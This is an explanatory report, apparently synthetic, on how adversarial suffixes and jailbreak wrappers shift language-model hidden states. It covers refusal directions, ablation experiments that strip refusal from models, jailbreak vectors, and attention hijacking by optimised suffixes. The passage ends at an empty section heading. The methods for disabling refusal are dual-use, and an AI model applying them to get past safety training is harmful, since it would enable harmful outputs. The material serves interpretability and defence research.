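# How adversarial prompts change the hidden states of large language models, and how the change is measured

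## Hidden states, adversarial prompts and what counts as a shift

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that offer one as a chat assistant train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. An adversarial prompt is an input designed to defeat this training, so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse or carries out a command its user never gave. An attack on refusal is usually called a jailbreak.

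The model computes a long series of vectors between prompt and reply, each a list of a few thousand numbers. Anyone with the model's weights can record these vectors, and researchers have done so for prompts with and without the adversarial text, mostly on models with published weights. Any two prompts produce different vectors, so a difference alone is not very informative. Interpreting it requires knowing where in the model it arises and what was compared.

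### From tokens to hidden states

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen 1.8B Chat, one of the smaller models in this literature, has 24 layers, and Llama-2 70B has 80. A hidden state is the vector for one token after a given layer. Many papers call it an "activation".

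Practically all chat models are decoder-only transformers, a design in which each layer adds to each token's vector twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and the two updates as

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

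$$\mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The equations leave out normalisation and the encoding of word order. Attn is attention, which mixes in information from token $i$ and the tokens before it, with weights that depend on their content. MLP is the feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. For example, a state that enters a layer as (2, 1) leaves as (1, 4) if attention adds (−1, 0) and the feed-forward block adds (0, 3). This running sum is called the residual stream. Because every layer only adds to it, a researcher can split a late state into the contributions of each layer and block, and see which of them added a given change.

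In these equations, attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so an adversarial string can change the states of other tokens only through attention. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that a token's state doesn't depend on later tokens. If an attacker appends a string to a request, the states at the request's own tokens therefore stay unchanged, and any shift can appear only at the string's tokens or later ones. Text placed before the request can also change the states at the request's tokens.

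### The chat template and the last token

The software around a chat model puts the user's message in a template, which has a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the opening marker cannot carry any information about the request, because it comes first. In this report, "template tokens" means the fixed tokens between the message and the reply, which can carry that information. They are convenient to measure because they are the same in every prompt, so if the hidden states there differ between two prompts, the difference comes from the context.

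Most studies read the hidden state at the last input token, called the last-token state. The model converts the final layer's version of this vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the first token of its reply. The first word is often a strong clue to whether the model is refusing. Gemma 2B generally opens its refusals with "I", so Arditi and colleagues could estimate how likely it was to refuse from the probability of that token, without generating a reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, describe reading the last token as the convention in the field. They also note that a model may stop refusing a request when the closing template marker is removed.

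Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes (small classifiers that read a property from hidden states) to detect harmful requests from the last-token state in three models. The probes missed many jailbreaks at the last token but detected harm in the same prompts when applied to earlier tokens. A small shift at the last token therefore does not show that the hidden states changed little elsewhere in the prompt.

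### Suffixes, wrappers and injected instructions

An adversarial suffix is a short string, usually unreadable, that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to a request. A wrapper is readable text around the request, such as a persona or a piece of fiction. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks, cover both with one definition: the attacker takes a harmful prompt that the model would refuse and applies a transformation,

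$$P_{\mathrm{j}} = \mathcal{T}(P_{\mathrm{harm}})$$

and the attack succeeds if the reply fulfils the intent of $P_{\mathrm{harm}}$. For a suffix, $\mathcal{T}$ leaves the request alone and adds to its end. Wrappers vary more. Some quote the request word for word, while others paraphrase it, and related attacks translate it or put it into a cipher. In those cases the attacked prompt no longer contains the original tokens, and only the template tokens are left to compare directly.

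Injected instructions do not fit the definition. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a travel page, and the page contains a line telling the model to recommend a particular hotel. Nobody has made a harmful request, and the command might be acceptable if the user had typed it. The model fails by following an instruction in text it was only supposed to summarise. There is no obvious reason why a measure built around refusal should detect this failure, and applying results on jailbreaks to injection requires separate evidence.

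### When an attack counts as successful

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attacked requests that a judge marks as answered harmfully. With a verdict $S_k$ of 1 or 0 for each of $N$ requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how many replies each request gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the common rule that a request counts as a success if the judge marks any of up to $K$ replies as a success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works one time in a hundred reaches about 60% over 90 attempts. They also sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests 100 times each with no attack, and half the requests counted as successes under a language-model judge.

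The last-token state depends only on the prompt, but the reply also depends on random sampling. The same state can therefore precede a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next, which makes it hard to relate hidden states to success. Arditi and colleagues avoid this problem with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt has one reply. When a study uses sampling, success is better thought of as the probability that a prompt succeeds.

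Then there is the judge. The cheapest kind searches the reply for stock phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Arditi and colleagues list 12 such phrases, among them "I'm sorry" and "I cannot"; the list in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) has 30. A harmfulness judge is a language model or trained classifier that assesses what the reply contains. One widely used scheme, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the reply is a refusal ($r$ = 1 or 0) and how specific and how convincing it is ($s$ and $c$, each from 1 to 5), and combines the answers:

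$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Nguyen and colleagues count a score of $z > 0.5$ as success. In an invented example, a prompt requests a fake review accusing a rival café of poisoning its customers, and the model replies, "Reviews matter a great deal to small cafés, and many people read several before choosing where to eat." The reply contains no refusal phrase, so the phrase count records a successful attack. A StrongREJECT judge would also find no refusal, but it would find almost nothing specific to the request. With $s = 1$ and $c = 2$, the score is $z = 1/8$, which counts as a failure.

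Phrase matching makes the same mistake on real replies. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and measured a success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching but 2.7% by the language-model judge. They checked 50 replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Phrase matching can also mistake a harmful reply for a refusal. Arditi and colleagues print a reply that opens with a stock refusal and then outlines the forbidden activity.

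Harmfulness judges are better than matching refusal phrases, but their accuracy varies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them against human labels. The best was JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies. On a second set, which left out plain refusals, about a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge flagged as successes were failures according to the human labels. JADES also led on this set, which is stronger evidence for it because a competing judge's developers built the second set, while JADES's own developers built the first. Studies also judge replies by different criteria. According to *JailMeter* (2026), some score toxicity and others harmfulness or breach of a usage policy. Many studies of hidden states still rely on refusal phrases.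 For instance, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* measures the refusal rate by counting replies that contain them.

### Measuring a shift

The basic experiment runs the model on a request $x$ and on the same request with adversarial text $a$, and records the state $h$ at the same layer and the same template token both times. The shift is

$$\Delta = h(x+a) - h(x)$$

Researchers then reduce this vector to a number, such as its length, the cosine of the angle between the two states, or its projection onto a chosen direction, which measures how far the state moved in that direction. A common choice is the refusal direction, the difference between the mean state on harmful requests and the mean state on harmless ones.

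Any added text moves the state, so the experiment needs a third run with harmless filler of the same length, such as random tokens. Suppose the plain request gives the toy state (4, 1), the request with a suffix gives (1, 4), and the request with filler gives (3, 3). The suffix has moved the state by $\sqrt{9+9} \approx 4.2$ and the filler by $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.2$, so much of the movement may be unrelated to the attack. Along the first axis, the state fell by 3 with the suffix and by 1 with the filler, which leaves a fall of 2 that the filler does not account for. This subtraction works for projections but not for distances. The two distances differ by about 2.0, but the two states with added text lie about 2.2 apart because they moved in different directions.

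Arditi and colleagues used this three-run design on 128 harmful requests, with a fresh random suffix each time, but they tested only one model (Qwen 1.8B Chat) and one adversarial suffix. Random tokens are a fair control there because both strings are gibberish. They would be a poor control for a role-play wrapper or an injected command. A better control for the wrapper is readable text of similar length and style around the same request, and for the injected command it is the same page with an innocuous sentence in the command's place. Models also split text into tokens differently, so Leong and colleagues, who matched each harmful request with a harmless one of equal token length, had to build a separate dataset for every model.

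### Four comparisons

Papers report a "shift" or "separation" based on quite different comparisons, and readers can easily mistake the result of one comparison for evidence about another.

Detection studies often compare attacked prompts with harmless ones. In one analysis, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) averages the size of hidden states at each layer over benign prompts and over jailbreak prompts, then takes the difference. This difference may help detect attacks, but the two groups can also differ in topic, length and style, and a harmful request with no attack would probably differ from the benign prompts too.

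The paired design described above compares attacked prompts with the same harmful requests in plain form, which holds the topic fixed. With a good control, it isolates how the adversarial text changed the hidden state. It does not show whether that change is related to the outcome, since failed attacks also change the state.

For that one can compare successful with failed attacks. Xu and colleagues define a "depth of disruption" for a single attack method. They average the hidden states of the prompts that worked, do the same for the prompts that failed, and take the distance between the two means:

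$$\mu = \mathrm{dist}\big(\bar{h}_{\mathrm{worked}},\ \bar{h}_{\mathrm{failed}}\big)$$

with cosine distance, for example, as dist. All the prompts come from one method, so they tend to resemble each other in form. The requests may not: if the attack works mainly on milder requests, $\mu$ will partly measure mildness. It also inherits every mistake of the judge. In the translation experiment, phrase matching would have put 144 of 150 cases among the successes, and the language-model judge 4.

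The remaining comparison leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's internal values during the run. In patching, a researcher copies a state from one run into another and measures the effect on some quantity $m$, such as the probability that the model complies. Leong and colleagues write the effect of replacing a state $\mathbf{r}$ as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\mathrm{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{r}_{\mathrm{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

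Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.05, and with probability 0.45 after a researcher replaces a hidden state with one copied from a harmless request. The effect of the replacement is 0.40. Nothing else in the run has changed, so the copied state caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence about cause than any distance between the hidden states of two groups of prompts. But it does not by itself show how an attack works, because a researcher can insert a vector that no prompt would produce. To explain an attack, a study has to show that the adversarial text moves the state in a particular way and that reversing this movement restores the refusal.

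## Measuring movement along the refusal direction

Projecting a hidden state onto the refusal direction reduces several thousand numbers to one. There is good experimental evidence, much of it from Arditi and colleagues, that this number affects whether a model refuses, at least in the models researchers examined first.

### From two averages to a direction

They ran each model on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. At every layer $l$ and template token $i$, they subtracted the mean harmless state from the mean harmful one:

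$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{harmful}}} h_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{harmless}}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

Researchers call this method difference in means. As a toy example, suppose two harmful requests give the states (5, 2) and (3, 0), and two harmless ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 1), and their difference is $\mathbf{r}$ = (3, 0). Dividing $\mathbf{r}$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (1, 0), which points the same way.

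Every combination of layer and template token yields its own vector, so a model with 24 layers and five template tokens has 120 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little effect on other behaviour. They describe the procedure as a set of heuristics and leave open what the vector represents, which might be "harm", "danger" or refusal. The average difference between the harmful and harmless requests also includes everything else that distinguishes them, including their topics.

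### Adding and removing the direction

A difference between two averages may have no influence on what the model does. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the chosen vector in two ways. To add it, they changed the states of all tokens at the layer the vector came from:

$$h' = h + \mathbf{r}$$

To remove it, they set the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ to zero for all tokens at every layer:

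$$h' = h - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}h$$

In the toy case, addition moves the harmless mean from (1, 1) to the harmful mean, (4, 1), and removal moves the harmful mean from (4, 1) to (0, 1). The direction is sufficient to cause refusal if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and refusal depends on the direction if removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones.

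Both tests worked in all 13 chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". With it removed, Qwen 72B complied with 78% of 159 harmful requests. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on three general benchmarks by at most 1.5 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

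In the Llama-2 family, the effect of removing the refusal direction depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests without its default system prompt and only 22.6% with it. The Qwen models showed no such gap.

Removal sets the projection to zero, which overshoots the average for harmless requests (1 in the toy case). An affine model of refusal corrects for this by using the harmless average as the baseline. *COSMIC* (2025), which introduces a way of choosing refusal directions without reading the model's output, reports that some models respond better to the affine treatment and others to the simpler one. In either case, a projection of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical values for harmful and harmless requests in that model.

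### Projection, push, orthogonal shift and cosine

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, give formal definitions of the quantities most useful for suffixes. With the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and the shift $\Delta = h(x+a) - h(x)$, they are:

$$\text{projection:}\quad p(h) = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}h$$

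$$\text{cosine:}\quad \cos(h,\hat{\mathbf{r}}) = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

$$\text{suffix push:}\quad p\big(h(x)\big) - p\big(h(x+a)\big) = -\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\Delta$$

$$\text{orthogonal shift:}\quad \lVert \Delta - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\Delta)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} \rVert$$

A positive push means the state moved away from refusal. The orthogonal shift is the length of the remaining movement, so it has no sign. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues compute the push with the full vector $\mathbf{r}$ instead of the unit vector, which multiplies the push by the length of $\mathbf{r}$. Comparing raw values between papers, or even between models, therefore requires checking the scale.

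Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), a plain harmful request gives the state (4, 1), the request with an adversarial suffix gives (1, 3), and the request with a random suffix gives (3.5, 3).

| | Plain request | Adversarial suffix | Random suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | (4, 1) | (1, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
| Projection | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Suffix push | – | 3 | 0.5 |
| Orthogonal shift | – | 2 | 2 |
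| Distance from plain request | – | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Cosine with refusal direction | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

The push is six times as large for the adversarial suffix as for the random one, but the distance is less than twice as large. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is the squared push plus the squared orthogonal shift: 9 + 4 = 13 for the adversarial suffix and 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 for the random one. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions orthogonal to the refusal direction, so movement unrelated to refusal can easily account for most of the distance.

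Cosine has a different problem, which is that it also depends on the other dimensions of the state. The random suffix lowers the projection by only an eighth, from 4 to 3.5, yet the cosine drops from 0.97 to 0.76 because the state has grown in the other dimension. If the state had moved from (4, 1) to (4, 5), the projection would not have changed, but the cosine would still have fallen to 0.62. Cosine is popular because hidden states tend to get longer in later layers, and dividing by length puts all layers on one scale. But a fall in cosine shows only that refusal makes up a smaller share of the state, so one needs the projection to tell whether the refusal component itself shrank.

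### Suffixes lower the refusal component

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat by measuring the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states and the refusal direction. They ran harmful requests alone, with random suffixes, and with the adversarial suffix, and used 128 harmless requests for comparison. The similarity was very high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests.

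The ambiguity of cosine similarity is less of a concern here, because the attention heads that normally write most strongly to the refusal direction wrote much less to it when the suffix was present. But this result comes from one suffix in one small model and could easily be atypical.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, and tested each one on requests it had not been optimised for. For each model, they plotted the cosine for the three most successful and three least successful suffixes. The most successful suffixes reduced the cosine a great deal, while the least successful barely reduced it.

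Failed suffixes are a better control than random tokens. They come from the same search as the successful ones and look like similar gibberish, so the main difference is that they do not work. The plot compares only the extremes, but a later section examines a regression that also associates a larger push with success for the thousands of suffixes in between.

Together, these experiments show fairly clearly that effective suffixes suppress the refusal component in several small and medium-sized models. The experiments do not cover wrappers.

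### Jailbreak vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, approached wrappers from the other side. They did not choose a direction in advance but averaged the shifts that each class of attack produced. For attack class $j$ and layer $l$, the jailbreak vector is

$$\mathbf{v}_j^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(h^{(l)}\big(\mathcal{T}_j(x)\big) - h^{(l)}(x)\Big)$$

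where $\mathcal{T}_j(x)$ is request $x$ after the attack has transformed it, and the states come from the last token of the instruction. If two requests shift by (−3, 2) and (−1, 4) under the same wrapper, its jailbreak vector is (−2, 3). Averaging over 282 requests cancels much of what is specific to any one of them and keeps what the attack does consistently.

They started with 26 attack types, including personas, fake encyclopedia articles, requests for poems, instructions not to refuse and optimised suffixes. They built vectors only for the types that worked on a given model, because vectors for failed attacks would have been hard to interpret. Most of the analysis covers four models that are relatively easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

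Within each model, the jailbreak vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosines between 0.49 and 0.66. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero. But the hidden states of transformers tend to cluster in a narrow cone, which can make any two vectors look similar, so Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery added two controls. One was a vector for translating harmful requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, and the other was an existing vector for happiness. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

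Neither control accounts for length, though. Most of these attacks add a lot of text around a request, and an Italian translation does not, so some of the similarity might reflect the extra text. A vector for the same requests surrounded by harmless filler would have helped test this.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery reran successful attacks of each type while subtracting a jailbreak vector from every token's state at a middle layer. They used vectors from the same attack type and from the other types, all scaled to equal length, and a random vector as a control. In a further test, they removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lay along a "harmfulness vector" and repeated the subtraction with the remainder. The harmfulness vector is a difference in means between harmful questions and harmless rewrites with nearly the same wording. Adding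 it makes models refuse harmless questions, so in this experiment it behaves much like a refusal direction.

Every attack in the table succeeded before the intervention, so the starting success rate is 100%. The figures are the average success rates afterwards.

| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same, without its harmfulness component | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
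| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

A vector from one class weakens attacks of other classes. Even the vector for optimised suffixes, which are unreadable, stopped all the successful attacks tested on both Vicuna models and Qwen. Results were similar for three Llama models, each tested with two or three attack types, with average success rates of 0% to 14% remaining. The random vector also lowered attack success, but often by making replies incoherent or irrelevant, whereas the jailbreak vectors mostly produced clear refusals.

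Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery infer that the different attacks share an underlying mechanism. That is plausible, but restored refusals are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because a vector can restore refusal without undoing what a particular attack did. Adding the refusal direction, for example, makes a model refuse even a question about yoga. In every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from the harmfulness vector, so subtracting them pushed the state back towards it. As the middle column shows, removing the harmfulness component took away a large part of the vectors' effect in Vicuna and Qwen, though they still did better than random ones. In MPT, removing it made almost no difference, so something else must restore refusal there.

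However, removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors barely reduced the cosine similarities between them. Most of their similarity therefore comes from other components, including some that may have little to do with refusal. A high cosine similarity between two attacks' vectors is not enough to show that the attacks defeat refusal in the same way.

### Cones of refusal directions

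If refusal depended on exactly one direction, any direction at right angles to it should have no effect on refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this by finding directions through a step-by-step search instead of by averaging hidden states. The search starts with a random vector and adjusts it until adding it causes refusal, and removing it stops refusal but leaves answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

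They found many such vectors and described them as cones. Given perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$, a cone contains every non-zero combination with no negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}$$

With $\mathbf{b}_1$ = (1, 0) and $\mathbf{b}_2$ = (0, 1), the vector (0.6, 0.8) belongs to the cone and (0.6, −0.8) does not. Every vector in a refusal cone should control refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues checked this by sampling 256 vectors from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As dimensions were added, more of the sampled vectors worked poorly, and quality fell faster in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones.

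Removing either of two perpendicular directions can be enough to stop refusal, partly because later layers transform what earlier layers produce. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the states in later layers also had a smaller component along the other, so perpendicular directions can belong to a single mechanism.

They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ pass if removing either one leaves the cosine with the other unchanged at every layer:

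$$\cos\big(h^{(l)},\boldsymbol{\lambda}\big)=\cos\big(h^{(l)}_{-\boldsymbol{\mu}},\boldsymbol{\lambda}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(h^{(l)},\boldsymbol{\mu}\big)=\cos\big(h^{(l)}_{-\boldsymbol{\lambda}},\boldsymbol{\mu}\big)$$

Here $h_{-\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ is the state in a run with $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ removed. A search for directions that nearly meet this condition found several in each model. Each additional direction was less effective on its own, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

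Vectors found by optimisation might lie in regions that no prompt reaches. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that would lower the model's activation along one of the independent directions. The suffixes they found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so text can reach at least one more direction that matters for refusal. Because these suffixes were optimised to lower that activation, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary attacks lower it too.

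### Does one direction still suffice?

Controlling refusal may take only one direction, even when several would work. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, count the dimensions a behaviour requires by adding directions until control stops improving, and they accept a change in behaviour only if the reply remains coherent. In Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and several different directions did about equally well. This fits with Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, since any one vector in a cone may be enough.

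Refusals were harder to control when Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports that one direction may also not be enough for harmful requests. Winninger trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless states, extracted the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest, and removed up to five of them. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The single direction in the table is the difference-in-means direction.

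| Model | Unedited | One direction removed | Five directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 19% |

Removing one direction works well in the smallest Qwen 3 model but hardly at all in the 8B and 14B models. Other ways of extracting a single direction reached at most 23% in the 8B model. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect in the 8B and 14B models, so general damage does not explain the rise from removing five directions.

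Size alone cannot explain why Qwen 3 8B resisted. Arditi and colleagues succeeded with one direction in a 72-billion-parameter model, and Wang and colleagues succeeded with one in a model as large as Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 models are newer and write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and either difference might matter. But being newer alone does not explain the resistance. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared earlier and later releases in five pairs and found that the later ones did not uniformly resist the removal of refusal.

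The extra directions are also harder to interpret than the first. In Qwen 3 8B, adding Winninger's second direction caused some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense, and adding the third or fourth did almost nothing. Removing these directions reduces refusals, but adding them does not reliably cause refusals, so it is unclear whether they represent refusal. In the 14B model, removing even five directions left most refusals in place, which could mean that refusal there is spread over many more dimensions or that the method picked the wrong ones.

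### An average over different refusals

Models also refuse for different reasons, and a single average mixes them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety-related categories were closer to each other than to the rest.

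Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. At full strength in Gemma, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in wording. A direction derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and one derived from requests that humanise the model produced reminders that it is not human. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which one direction leads models to cite a lack of knowledge and another leads them to cite safety.

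Removing the directions showed much clearer differences between the categories. On the same set of harmful requests that Gemma had refused, removing the direction computed from any single category reversed at most 14% of the refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81%, and the same approach reversed 70% in Llama 3 8B and 87% in Qwen 7B. Since the mixture also yields only one direction, when a single direction fails, the cause may be that it was computed from a narrow set of requests. Joad and colleagues infer that the categories share a common core.

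In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) concluded that several directions capture refusal better than one. They divided the harmful states into 16 neighbourhoods and subtracted the harmless mean from the centre of each, which gave 16 related directions. Removing a well-chosen handful of these suppressed refusal more effectively than removing the single difference-in-means direction. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they searched many combinations for the best one. Still, it suggests that averaging all the harmful states together can hide differences between neighbourhoods that matter for refusal.

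Mistaken refusals of harmless requests appear to be even more varied. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that accounting for 80% of the variation in their hidden states takes substantially more dimensions than it does for harmful requests. This is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide, because hidden states can differ in ways that don't affect refusal.

### What a single projection misses

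Suppose that refusal in the toy model also depends on the second coordinate. A suffix that moves a request from (4, 3) to (4, 0) would then weaken refusal, even though its push along (1, 0) is zero. Its orthogonal shift would be 3, but a harmless change of style could produce the same number. A single direction therefore isn't enough to tell how much of the orthogonal shift affects refusal.

One remedy is to measure movement along several refusal directions, with a separate signed projection for each. In the toy example, the total length of the movement across both directions would just be plain distance again, because the two directions span the whole plane, and plain distance is sensitive to added text. Every direction still needs random suffixes as a control.

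The measured movement also depends on the requests used to compute the direction. If a direction computed from one category of requests has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction that matters for the request under attack, a movement of 3 along the second direction measures as only 1.5 along the first. An attack may therefore look weak because the computed direction is a poor match for the request.

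Finally, anyone can compute a difference in means for a model with published weights, even if the resulting direction doesn't control refusal. Removing the direction stopped refusals in Qwen 1.8B Chat, so a large shift along it is evidence that an attack disabled refusal. The same shift would be much weaker evidence in Qwen 3 8B, where removing the direction left 93% of harmful requests unanswered. Researchers need to repeat the removal test on each model before using its projections to judge whether an attack disabled refusal.

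## How a suffix changes the last-token state through attention

A successful adversarial suffix lowers the refusal component of the hidden state at the last template token. It cannot change the hidden states at the request's tokens, because it comes after them. The suffix can affect the last token only through attention. Researchers have studied this effect by blocking attention connections, copying values between runs, and calculating how much each part of the prompt contributes.

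### From the suffix to the template tokens

Each layer has several attention heads, whose outputs add up in the residual stream. For a token $i$, a head scores that token and every token before it, then converts the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, write the head's output, again without normalisation, as

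$$\mathrm{Head}^{(l,h)}(\mathbf{x}_i)=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^{(l,h)}\,W_{OV}^{(l,h)}\,\mathbf{x}_j$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ is fixed after training and determines what the head copies from each token.

A suffix can change this sum by taking weight away from the request and by adding its own content. Suppose a head at the last token gives 0.8 of its weight to the request and 0.2 to the template. The request's content measures 5 along the refusal direction and the template's measures 0, so the head writes 0.8 × 5 = 4. With a suffix, the weights become 0.4 for the request, 0.1 for the template and 0.5 for the suffix. If the suffix's content measures 0, the head writes 0.4 × 5 = 2, although nothing at the request's tokens has changed. If the suffix's content measures −2, the head writes 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.

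The information may also travel in stages. Attention can move information from the request to a suffix token, and then to a template token in a later layer. Information that reaches an early template token can also move on to the last one. Tokens in the reply can attend directly to the suffix too.

### Blocking the route

Attention knockout removes a route to test whether it matters. The researcher sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the head converts them into weights. Those weights become zero, and the others scale up to sum to one. In the toy head, knocking out the suffix returns the other weights to 0.8 and 0.2, and the head writes 4 again.

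If a researcher blocks attention from every template token to the suffix in every layer, no content from the suffix can reach the template. The template's hidden states should then be close to those for the request without the suffix. They may not be identical, because the suffix still moves the template further from the request and the model encodes position.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) applied knockout to 1,200 suffixes from GCG, the best-known automated search for adversarial suffixes. They tested Gemma2-2B with 741 harmful requests, whereas Arditi and colleagues' experiment used a single suffix. They found that the attack depends critically on the route from the suffix to the template tokens. The reply's tokens can still attend to the suffix when this route is knocked out, so that attention alone does not seem to be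 enough for the attack to work.

Knockout shows whether an attack needs a particular attention path, but not whether the information carried along that path is enough to change the outcome. Patching can test this, and Ben-Tov and colleagues used it on 300 matched pairs. They concluded from the knockout and patching experiments that the attack works through the flow of information to the final template tokens, just before the reply.

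### The dominance score

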